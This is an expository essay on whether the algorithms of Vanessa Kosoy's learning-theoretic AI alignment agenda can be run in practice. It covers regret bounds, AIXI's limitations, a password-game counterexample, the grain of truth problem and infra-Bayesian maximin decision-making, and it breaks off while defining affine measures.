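# Whether the Algorithms of the Learning-Theoretic Alignment Agenda Can Be Run in Practice

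## What is the learning-theoretic agenda, and why does it want new algorithms?

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2018 and restated it in 2023. She wants a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making that would let someone write down an algorithm, prove under stated assumptions that it behaves well, and then build it. Engineers develop most AI today in the opposite order, training a large neural network first and then testing it to find out what it does.

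### How engineers train and test a neural network

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. A program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this on fresh examples, often millions of times. Later stages usually use a score from human raters or an automatic checker instead of the next word, and similar adjustments make high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows at any stage.

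To judge the result, engineers run the network on examples that they kept out of training. Suppose 10,000 test questions are drawn at random from some source and the network fails on none of them. Then, with 95% confidence, its failure rate on further questions from that source is below about 3 in 10,000. This bound applies only to questions from that source. The test can't distinguish between two networks that agree on every test question but disagree widely on questions of another type.

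According to *Learning Theory*, one of the UK AI Security Institute's research agendas, a model that does well on its training loss may still act unsafely when the inputs change, when an adversary writes the worst possible prompt, when the reward signal fails to capture what the designers wanted, or when human oversight breaks down.

Kosoy worries about one especially large change of inputs. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says she thinks people need an AI strong enough to defend them against dangerous AIs that others might build. Making an AI that is merely harmless is trivial, she points out, since an algorithm that does nothing is harmless. A defensive AI would have to model the world and make long-term plans at a superhuman level, and a network trained to imitate human text has seen no examples of that. Its good behaviour would have to carry over to situations far from its training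 data, and she sees no reason to be confident that it would.

A theory of why neural networks work could supply those grounds, but Kosoy tells Petillo that no adequate one exists. Engineers found the important ingredients, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, mostly by trial and error. Theorists can prove that in some situations one network cannot feasibly learn to copy another. Networks still learn a great deal about real problems, presumably because the real world has some structure that suits them, but nobody has described that structure mathematically except in simplified cases such as networks of two or three layers. The theory of support vector machines, an older method that sorts data by drawing a boundary through it, is close to complete, but no one expects a support vector machine to run a defence against a superhuman adversary. The agenda therefore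 aims for new algorithms that have the capabilities of modern AI and that mathematicians can prove things about.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that takes actions and receives observations, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. Kosoy uses the word only for systems, such as humans, that learn sophisticated models of the world and use them to make long-term plans towards goals. At each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does after every possible history of observations.

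Suppose a controller runs a greenhouse. Every hour it either waters the plants or waits, and it gets a reward of 1 if the soil is moist and 0 if the soil is dry or waterlogged. One can describe the greenhouse as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a list of states (dry, moist, waterlogged), a list of actions, and a table giving the probability of each next state for each state and action. For example, watering dry soil might make it moist with probability 0.9. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

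The controller does not know the table when it starts. It might have a hundred candidate tables for a hundred types of soil. These form its hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the environment that it can consider. Its prior is the set of weights it gives to those candidates before it has seen any data. As observations come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the tables that predicted them well. Planning is finding the best policy for a known table, while learning is harder because the controller has to do well without knowing the table.

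Even planning could be slow if a computer had to try every way of assigning an action to each state. With two actions, there are only $2^3 = 8$ ways for three states, but $2^{50}$, about a million billion, for 50 states. Some planning algorithms avoid this search and run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time grew as the cube of the number of states, 50 states would take on the order of 125,000 steps. Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm feasible if it runs in polynomial time.

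Some problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large family, including many in scheduling and routing, for which no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm and few people expect one. NP-hardness results concern a problem's worst instances and usually assume that the answer must be exact or nearly exact. Special cases may still be easy, and much of the hope for the agenda rests on them.

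The running time also depends on the size of the world. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is fast for a greenhouse with three states. But a world of 20 objects, each in one of 10 conditions, has $10^{20}$ states, and the same algorithm is too slow to run.

### Regret

Learning costs something. While the controller is still finding out how the soil behaves, it will water at the wrong times, and a controller that knew the right table from the start would collect more reward. Regret measures the difference. Over $T$ steps it is the best total reward that an agent with the right hypothesis could guarantee, minus the reward that the learner obtained:

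$$R(T) = V^*(T) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*(T)$ is the best guaranteed total. When a hypothesis gives exact probabilities, as the greenhouse tables do, the guaranteed total is the average over chance. Kosoy also works with hypotheses that give only a set of probability distributions (a credal set), and then the guaranteed total is the average under the least favourable distribution in the set.

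A regret bound is a proved upper limit on this number. Suppose a learner's regret after $T$ steps is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, with rewards between 0 and 1. After a million steps, the learner has lost at most 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per step. After only 100 steps the limit is 100, which is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 100 in 100 steps. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.001 per step takes a hundred million steps. The limit on the total grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the limit on the average falls towards zero. By contrast, a learner that settles into a bad habit and loses 0.05 per step has lost 50,000 after a million steps, and it will keep losing at that rate forever.

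### What the agenda is for

Kosoy came to the subject through Jürgen Schmidhuber's and Marcus Hutter's papers on general AI. She worked on it in her spare time until the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to study catastrophic risk from AI, began to fund her. Others at the institute tried to base a theory of agents on mathematical logic, while she built on learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what an algorithm can learn, from how much data and in how much time.

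Kosoy's 2018 statement of the agenda proposed a method for giving an AI human values, called learning by teaching. The AI offers advice to a person and watches what the person does with it. If the person's behaviour changes permanently, the AI counts the advice as useful, and a separate mechanism gives partial protection against manipulative advice. In Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the leading proposal is Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol in which an AI finds its user, infers the user's goals and pursues them. The later statement also emphasises infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. Readers had come to mistake that theory for the whole agenda, which was one of her reasons for writing a new overview. Since then, Kosoy has posted a thesis with regret analysis for an infra-Bayesian version of a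 standard choice problem, and work with collaborators on regret bounds for robust decision-making.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives three reasons why alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents, and they make very different demands on computation. One is that a theory supplies concepts. Engineers who understand heat, work and entropy think better about engines even when they calculate nothing, and Kosoy expects a theory of agents to help AI designers in the same way. If that were the only benefit, it would hardly matter whether the algorithms could run. Another reason is extrapolation. Experiments alone cannot show how a result will carry over to larger systems or new domains, but experiments combined with theory sometimes can. This benefit doesn't require running the agenda's algorithms either, since the theory could be about systems that other people build with other methods.

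The remaining reason is proof, and it is the one that needs an algorithm. Kosoy compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in cryptography. A cryptographer who proves a cipher secure normally shows that anyone who could break it could also solve a famous mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers. The cipher's security then depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, which the proof doesn't establish but which mathematicians have tried and failed to refute for decades. The proof also doesn't protect a user who picks a birthday as a password. Similarly, Kosoy writes, a proof that an AI design is aligned would reduce the problem to checking the assumptions of the model, and someone would then have to verify that they hold in the actual machine.

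The comparison with cryptography is fair up to a point, but the assumptions differ. Cryptographers rely on a few precise statements about numbers. According to Kosoy, checking the assumptions of an alignment proof might require knowledge from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and no one has spent decades trying to refute those assumptions, as people have with the cryptographic ones. A proof would still be better than a chain of informal steps with hidden assumptions, which is her main point.

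### AIXI and its five problems

The agenda starts from a model of an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents it as a complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent, developed in a series of papers that led to a book in 2005. AIXI's hypothesis class consists of every computer program that could be generating what the agent observes. Its prior, the Solomonoff prior, favours short programs: a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight

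$$w(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

so that a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits. This is Occam's razor as arithmetic. At each step AIXI throws out the programs that contradict its observations so far. It then looks ahead over all the sequences of actions and observations that might follow, averages over the surviving programs by weight, and takes the action that leads to the highest expected total reward.

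No computer can do this. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance, so the weights in the average are uncomputable. Even if the weights were computable, looking ahead would take too much computation. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are $4^{20}$ branches after 20 steps, about a trillion.

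*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names five problems with AIXI as a theory of agents:

1. Limited computation. If one caps the running time of the programs, the agent becomes computable but is typically still far too slow. The classes of environment that do have fast algorithms leave out irreversible mistakes, seldom favour simple hypotheses, and are too poor to describe the real world.
2. Guarantees that hold in each environment. AIXI does best on average over its prior, which does not mean that it does well in the one universe where it has to act. Kosoy wants regret bounds or something like them, including for the case where the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class.
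3. Goals about things the agent does not observe. AIXI's goal depends only on the signals it receives, while a person can care how many people have malaria without ever meeting one of them.
4. The agent's privileged viewpoint. AIXI counts a hypothesis as simple if it gives a short description of the agent's own inputs, whereas physicists look for short equations about particles and fields, which would become monstrous if someone rewrote them as a description of what one eye sees.
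5. Recognising agents. AIXI defines an ideal agent for a given goal, but an AI that is to learn a person's values has to work in the other direction, from the behaviour of a very imperfect agent to its goals.

An agent can do well on average over its prior without doing well in this universe. Kosoy's example is an agent that gives serious weight to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. The hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favors simplicity may well give it that much weight. The agent then never lifts its arm, which is no mistake by the standard of its own prior, and so it never finds out that nothing would have happened.

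The problem of limited computation can't be solved separately from the other four, because each repair to AIXI changes what a hypothesis is. Under infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis becomes a set of distributions. In the theory that removes the privileged viewpoint, it also has to describe which computations the universe is running. Kosoy notes that one might want a prior with fast learning and planning for each of these richer versions as well, so a fast algorithm for ordinary MDPs would not be enough.

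*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proves a safety property for an agent that is related to AIXI and that nobody can build. It argues that "future AI" is too vague a notion to prove anything about, so the analysis needs a definite algorithm, even an intractable one. The hope is that once tractable general intelligence exists, designers could carry over the features that made the intractable version safe, "with proper analysis and justification", though much of that work remains unfinished.

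Readers who reviewed Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagree about whether the work is worth doing. One thinks the agenda is underrated because, if AI systems soon do alignment research in bulk, someone must supply them with well-posed problems. Another replies that safety research in the setting of AIXI is overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating the research. Marcus Ogren, who discloses that he is married to Kosoy, calls a provably aligned AI a good main plan but thinks the agenda is far more likely to help in smaller ways, by warning of unknown pitfalls and giving other researchers partial tools. Those smaller benefits could arrive even if no algorithm from the agenda ever ran, but the main plan requires one that runs.

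The main plan therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the algorithms can run, meaning that some learner with a proved guarantee handles a rich enough class of hypotheses in a feasible amount of time. The second is whether, if engineers have to use a faster approximation, it keeps the guarantee. In the mildest case, the losses from approximation add to the exact learner's regret. Suppose that regret is at most $10\sqrt{T}$, and a faster planner gives up a further 0.05 of reward per step without affecting what the agent learns. After a million steps, the bound on total loss is 60,000 instead of 10,000, and the bound on average loss levels off near 0.05 instead of shrinking to zero. That might be acceptable for a greenhouse, but a small error per step may be enough to break a guarantee that an AI will never take some catastrophic action.

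## What does a regret bound promise, and what must be true for it to hold?

A regret bound can apply to every environment in the hypothesis class, or only to the average regret over the prior. The agenda's goal is the first kind, which is stronger but hard to get outside small, well-behaved problems.

### Average-case and per-environment guarantees

An average-case guarantee puts a limit on the Bayesian regret,

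$$\mathrm{BReg}(T)=\sum_{\theta}\zeta(\theta)\,R_\theta(T)$$

where $\zeta(\theta)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\theta$ and $R_\theta(T)$ is the learner's expected regret when $\theta$ is true. Suppose the greenhouse controller gives equal weight to a hundred tables. It learns ninety-nine of them at no cost, but on the one for peat it earns nothing, while an informed controller would earn 1 per hour. Its Bayesian regret is only 0.01 per hour, which looks excellent, and anyone who grows plants in peat has lost everything.

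A bound on the average regret also bounds the regret in each environment. No learner can do better in expectation than an agent that already knows the right table, so no term in the sum is negative, and therefore $R_\theta(T)\le \mathrm{BReg}(T)/\zeta(\theta)$. With a hundred equal weights, the regret on peat is at most a hundred times the average. Under a prior that favours simplicity, though, a hypothesis that takes $K$ bits to describe has weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the factor is about $2^K$. For a 100-bit hypothesis the factor is about $10^{30}$, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

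A per-environment (or "frequentist") guarantee limits $R_\theta(T)$ for each $\theta$ separately. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives several reasons for wanting one. She proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is the best possible given that fact. Learning which hypothesis is true then means converging to the best behaviour for that hypothesis, and a regret bound measures how fast this happens. Designers of an alignment protocol would need to know that rate, for example to check that an AI could learn a person's values from the available data in a practical amount of time. An average-case guarantee also would not rule out her agent that never lifts its left arm.

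Her remaining reason comes from evolution. It selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that something like a per-environment guarantee holds for intelligent agents in general, but rocket design may have more in common with the ancestral environment than it seems to.

### What a standard bound depends on

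*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) gives the best-known bound for learning an unknown MDP. The bound depends on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, the horizon $T$ (the number of steps) and the diameter $D$, which the paper introduced. The diameter is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the best policy for doing so, for the pair of states where this number is largest.

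Suppose that each hour of waiting in the greenhouse dries the soil by one stage with probability 0.2. The soil then takes 5 hours on average to go from waterlogged to moist and another 5 to go from moist to dry. Watering works faster than drying, so no other change between states takes longer than these 10 hours, and the diameter is 10.

The algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues analyse, UCRL2, works by optimism. It keeps the set of all tables that are statistically plausible given the data so far, picks the plausible table under which it could earn the most, and follows the best policy for that table. If the table is right, the learner earns what it hoped for. Otherwise it soon collects data that count against the table. It recomputes its policy whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret satisfies

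$$R(T)\;\le\;34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\,\log(T/\delta)}$$

where the benchmark is $T$ times the best long-run average reward.

For the greenhouse, $S=3$, $A=2$ and $D=10$. With $\delta=0.05$ and a million hours (114 years), the right-hand side is about 5.9 million. The controller can't lose more than 1 per hour, or one million in total, so the bound gives no information. It first drops below the trivial limit of 1 per hour after about 43 million hours, or 4,900 years. A corollary of the theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.05 per step after about 45 billion steps, which would take five million years in a real greenhouse and about half a day in a simulator that runs a million steps per second.

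A sensible controller would probably learn to run a three-state greenhouse well within weeks. The bound is so loose because it has to cover every MDP with those values of $S$, $A$ and $D$, and because the proof uses generous constants. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) later reduced the bound's growth to $\sqrt{DSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

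No algorithm can do much better than that without further assumptions. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, and any $S$ and $A$ of at least 10 with a large enough diameter and horizon, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. Suppose the world of 20 objects described earlier, which has $10^{20}$ states, has 10 actions and a diameter of 400. Then for every algorithm there is an MDP of that size on which the expected regret over the first $DSA = 4\times10^{23}$ steps averages at least 0.015 per step. A computer simulating a trillion steps per second would need more than 12,000 years to run that many. The theorem concerns the hardest MDP of a given size, so a learner can do better only if its world has structure it can exploit.

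Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable too. A learner that explores will sometimes enter a bad part of the MDP, and it may need $D$ steps to get back. As $D$ grows to infinity, the bad part becomes a trap. Some authors replace the diameter with the bias span, which measures how much the starting state affects an optimal agent's total reward. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) pursues the best possible bound of this kind with an algorithm that is feasible to run. The bias span can stay finite where the diameter is infinite, for example when an MDP has a few harmless start-up states to which the agent never returns. Another advantage, which Kosoy notes, is that a bounded bias span allows infinitely many states, whereas with two actions a diameter of $D$ caps the number of states at roughly $2^D$. The drawback is that it depends on the reward function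 as well as the environment.

### The password game

For an agent in the real world, the number of states is the most damaging quantity in these formulas. A world with $10^{20}$ states may have a short description, such as "20 objects that don't interact, each following this small table", and it seems reasonable to hope that a learner would need data in proportion to the description instead of the number of states. In symbols, one might hope for

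$$R(T)\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(K^{\alpha}\,D^{\beta}\,T^{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma<1$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment, including how its states relate to what the agent observes, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $K$ is roughly the amount of information there is to learn. For bandits, which are repeated choice problems without states, Russo and Van Roy proved a bound in this spirit, with regret growing as the square root of the prior's entropy.

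Kosoy shows with a simple game that no such bound can hold for MDPs. A terminal has two keys, 0 and 1, and a secret password of $n$ bits. The state is the string typed so far. When the learner types the last bit, the terminal opens if the whole string is right, and otherwise it clears the string without showing which bits were wrong. Once the terminal is open, the learner gets a reward of 1 per step for as long as it keeps pressing 0. It gets no reward otherwise.

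Let $n=40$. The description is short, since it contains just the rules and the 40 bits of the password. The diameter is only 79 steps. In the worst case, the learner has just typed one wrong digit and needs 39 more keystrokes to clear the string and 40 to type the password. There are no traps. Yet the learner can only try the $2^{40}$ (about 1.1 trillion) passwords one after another, which takes about $5.5\times10^{11}$ attempts on average.

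Suppose the rules take 60 bits to write down, so that $K=100$, and set $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$ with no hidden constant. Trying half of all the passwords takes $2.2\times10^{13}$ steps, and for that horizon the hoped-for bound allows a regret of about $3.7\times10^{10}$. At that point the terminal is still closed with probability one half, while an informed agent would have opened it after 40 steps, so the expected regret is at least $1.1\times10^{13}$, about 300 times the limit. Larger exponents would make the bound hold for $n=40$, but they only raise the limit by some power of $n$, while the number of passwords doubles with every extra bit, so every bound of this form fails for some longer password.

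Jaksch and colleagues' theorem still holds because this MDP has $2^{40}$ states, which makes their bound enormous. No algorithm can achieve the hoped-for bound, so Kosoy attributes the problem to how theorists formulate guarantees, not to a defect in any agent. Small changes make the game easy. If the terminal beeped after each correct digit, the learner would need at most about 40 failed attempts, although the game's description would be hardly any longer and its diameter much the same.

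A small number of states doesn't help either if the learner can't see them. A machine needs only about 80 states to check a 40-bit password, enough to record how many digits have come in and whether they were all right. If the learner sees only its own keystrokes, the lock is just as hard to open. Kosoy notes that the problem already arises in small regular decision processes, environments of this type in which the history of actions and observations determines a state that the learner has to work out. Ronca and De Giacomo avoid it by assuming that an agent pressing keys at random would reach every state with high probability. Kosoy considers this assumption a useful start but clearly not general enough. The 40-bit lock violates it badly, since a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion.

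Her proposed repair separates epistemic uncertainty, about things a learner can work out from evidence, from aleatoric uncertainty, about things that are effectively random. Bayesian regret already treats the two differently, depending on how one writes the hypotheses. If each password is a separate hypothesis, the benchmark is an agent that knows the password, and the regret is huge. If the only hypothesis is "a terminal with a random password", the benchmark agent also has to guess, and the best learner has zero regret. The learner's expected observations and best policy are the same in both cases, so only the benchmark differs.

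To draw this line for environments in general, Kosoy borrows an idea from algorithmic statistics. Split a nearly shortest description into a program, which holds the structure, and an input to that program, which holds the random remainder. Let $P$ be the length of the shortest program that still gives a total within a few bits, $c$, of the minimum $K$. The new hope is a bound of the form

$$R(T)\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta(K+c-P)}\,D^{\beta}\,T^{\gamma}\right)$$

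with another constant $\eta$. For the terminal, $P$ is about 60 and the random remainder about 40 bits, so the bound contains a factor of about $2^{40\eta}$ and the password game no longer contradicts it. For an environment with 100 bits of pure structure, the exponential factor nearly disappears.

Nobody has proved this bound. Its formula also allows the same exponential regret for the beeping terminal as for the silent one, because both have the same split between structure and randomness, even though anyone could learn the beeping one in minutes. Kosoy also sketches a version that averages over a family of environments and adds a factor for the family's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent things to learn. This dimension would have to be small for beeping terminals and enormous for silent ones. When she wrote, theorists had several candidate dimensions for reinforcement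 learning but no proof that any was the right one, though she has since credited Foster and colleagues with significant progress.

### When the true environment is missing

All of these bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class. The proof for UCRL2 relies directly on this assumption, because the optimistic choice is safe only if the true table is among the plausible ones. If someone opens the greenhouse roof every afternoon, how fast the soil dries depends on the hour. None of the controller's tables includes the hour, so the theorem no longer applies.

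Jaksch and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the table changes a limited number of times, giving $\ell$ tables in all, a version of UCRL2 that restarts at intervals has a regret bound that grows as $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. This works for a few changes, but a roof that opens and closes every day changes the table about $T/12$ times in $T$ hours. The bound then grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing.

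A designer who had thought of the roof would add the hour to the state, but an agent in the real world can't include everything that matters. A learner is generally feasible only if planning is feasible for each of its hypotheses, so the hypotheses have to be far simpler than the world. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. It fails when the environment contains other agents of similar or greater power, for example when two agents run similar source code or when one can predict the other's actions.

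### Two players who model each other

Two players who try to learn each other's strategies show why a bigger hypothesis class doesn't solve this. In each round of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and otherwise Bob wins. Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him, but Bob chooses by simulating her, so her simulation has to include herself simulating Bob, and it never ends.

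Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem. Each player assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, gives every strategy in the class positive weight, and plays the best response to those beliefs. The beliefs contain a grain of truth if these best responses are also in the class. Otherwise, at least one player faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class that player assumed.

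Very small classes can pass this test. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example that Kalai and Lehrer gave when they posed the problem in the 1990s. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some round $t$ or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also in the class. But the class describes hardly any real opponents. At the other extreme, the class of all strategies is so large that no prior can give each of them positive weight.

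Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a rich class in between, using a reflective oracle, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues extended and corrected their work. The oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions such as "would this program, on this input, print heads with probability above one half?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. Such questions normally lead to paradox. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print heads than tails, then print the side the oracle calls less likely. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program prints tails, and if it always answers "no", the program prints heads, so both answers are wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. If it answers by tossing a coin, the program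 prints each side half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's behaviour.

Programs with this oracle can compute a class of strategies that includes every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players from this class can learn to play well against one another in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules at the start. As the rounds continue, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1. In unknown games the players use Thompson sampling, because Bayes-optimal agents over very broad classes may explore too little to find the best behaviour. Each player draws one hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again.

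Earlier theorists had shown that results like this were impossible under certain conditions, which this construction does not meet. Foster and Young, for example, showed that if small random amounts are added to the payoffs in matching pennies, the players almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomizes only when both choices are worth exactly the same to it, and the random amounts break such ties. In the reflective-oracle class, the oracle can influence the players' estimates enough to make the ties exact.

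Researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. Wyeth and colleagues call their result a formal and general solution, while Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as open despite some recent progress with reflective oracles. They disagree partly about what a solution has to supply. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a computer can print a series of guesses that eventually come as close as one likes to the right answer, but no one can tell how close the current guess is. The convergence theorem also has no rate, so it gives no regret bound that one could put numbers into.

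Kosoy raises a different objection in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Many reflective oracles exist, and the theorem requires all the players to use the same one. In effect, this assumes that someone coordinated the agents' designs in advance. That might be acceptable for AI systems from one laboratory, but an AI that has to deal with humans or with rivals' systems can't count on it. I find this objection more serious in practice, because faster computers would not remove it.

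### Competing with the best hypothesis available

Learning theory has an older answer to unrealizable problems, called agnostic learning. The learner gives up the aim of matching an agent that knows the true environment and settles for doing about as well as the best option in its class. In reinforcement learning, such a guarantee could take the form

$$R(T)\;\le\;f(T)+c\,T\,d(\mu,H)$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, and $d(\mu,H)$ is the distance from the true environment $\mu$ to the nearest hypothesis in the class $H$. The second term is a constant loss per step, like the one that a faster planner adds. If the nearest hypothesis is so poor that this loss comes to 0.5 per step, the guarantee still holds and is nearly useless.

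Agnostic learning is well understood for prediction, where a learner can check every hypothesis against the same data. A weather forecaster who predicted rain can see afterwards how all the rival forecasts would have scored. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of the policy it tried, so with $N$ policies to choose from, its regret grows as $\sqrt{N}$, as Kosoy and Pathak point out for bandits. With two actions and 50 states, $N=2^{50}$, and a bound of $\sqrt{NT}$ only becomes informative after about a million billion trials. The password game has the same problem, because the class contains one policy for each password and competing with the best of them means finding the password.

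Other agents make the problem worse because they remember what the learner has done. Suppose Alice repeats the prisoner's dilemma with an opponent who cooperates until she defects and then defects forever. If she defects once to see what happens, she can never find out what steady cooperation would have earned. Jaksch and colleagues mention a related result by Yu and colleagues, who showed that an opponent who sets the rewards in response to the learner's past actions can force a loss that grows in proportion to time.

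Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of the form above for learners that estimate the value of actions directly, without modelling the environment. But according to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic reinforcement learning usually needs an infeasible amount of data, and only very simple problems have good bounds. Kosoy also remarks that a Bayes-optimal agent does not seem to satisfy an agnostic bound automatically, although it does satisfy ordinary regret bounds when learning is realizable. Her own approach still assumes that some hypothesis is true, but lets each hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified by giving a credal set instead of a single distribution.

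## How does an infra-Bayesian agent decide, and has one been run?

Suppose the greenhouse soil dries by one stage in an hour of waiting with probability 0.2 if the roof is shut and 0.6 if it is open. None of the controller's tables can fit both cases, but an infra-Bayesian controller can consider the looser hypothesis that the probability lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 in every hour. This hypothesis leaves out the roof, but it is true whatever people do with the roof.

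Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy set out the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Kosoy says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that the idea comes from imprecise probability theory, which mostly decision theorists and economists had used. Appel and Kosoy want an agent that behaves well whenever its environment has some easily computed property, however complicated the rest may be. For a stream of bits, the property might be that every other bit is 0. An agent could learn this and profit from it without ever predicting the remaining bits. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), also presents the theory as an answer to unrealizable problems.

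### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, which ensures in the examples here that some member really is the worst. For a credal set $C$ and a payoff $f$, the lower expectation is the smallest average payoff that any member of the set allows:

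$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f]=\min_{\mu\in C}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

A maximin agent computes this number for every available policy and picks the policy with the largest. Diffractor and Vanessa describe this as a game against "Murphy", an imaginary opponent who sees the agent's policy and then chooses the worst environment the hypothesis permits.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability $p$, and the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. A Bayesian agent needs a prior on $p$. If the prior is uniform, the expected reward of A is 0.6, so the agent takes A. A maximin agent compares lower expectations, which are 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so it takes B.

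If $p$ is 0.3, the Bayesian averages 0.2 less per round than it would with B. If $p$ is 0.9, the maximin agent averages 0.4 less per round than an agent that knows $p$. The maximin agent has the better worst-case average, 0.5 against 0.3, but its largest possible shortfall is also greater.

If the agents play many rounds and $p$ never changes, the Bayesian corrects its mistake quickly. Four payouts in the first ten pulls of A bring its estimate down to about 0.47, and it switches to B. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the same way if it treats each value of $p$ as a separate hypothesis. Each hypothesis then contains one distribution, so taking the minimum changes nothing and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The whole interval is the right hypothesis when $p$ may change from round to round for reasons the agent can't model, perhaps because a competitor sets it. A long run of payouts from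 A is then no evidence about the next one. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which nobody can justify attaching probabilities.

Suppose an agent considers two possibilities, $p=0.3$ and $p=0.9$. If it gives them equal prior weights, A is worth 0.6. If it has Knightian uncertainty between them, A is worth 0.3. It can also have both kinds of uncertainty at once, for instance by averaging over the details within each of two worlds, one dangerous and one safe, without assigning a probability to which one it is in.

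### The update rule

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set causes trouble, and Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate it with a coin. The agent sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails" and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the agent's four deterministic plans have these average rewards:

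| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. If the coin lands heads, a naive update leaves both environments as candidates, because heads was equally likely in each. Saying "heads" then gives 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If it says "heads", its guarantee, calculated from the start, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

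The repair is to keep a record of what the agent stood to gain had the coin landed the other way. Instead of a probability distribution, the agent stores an affine measure (or a-measure), which is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Here $\mu$ is a distribution, $\lambda$ a scale factor and $b$ an offset, and the pair's value for a payoff $f$ is

$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

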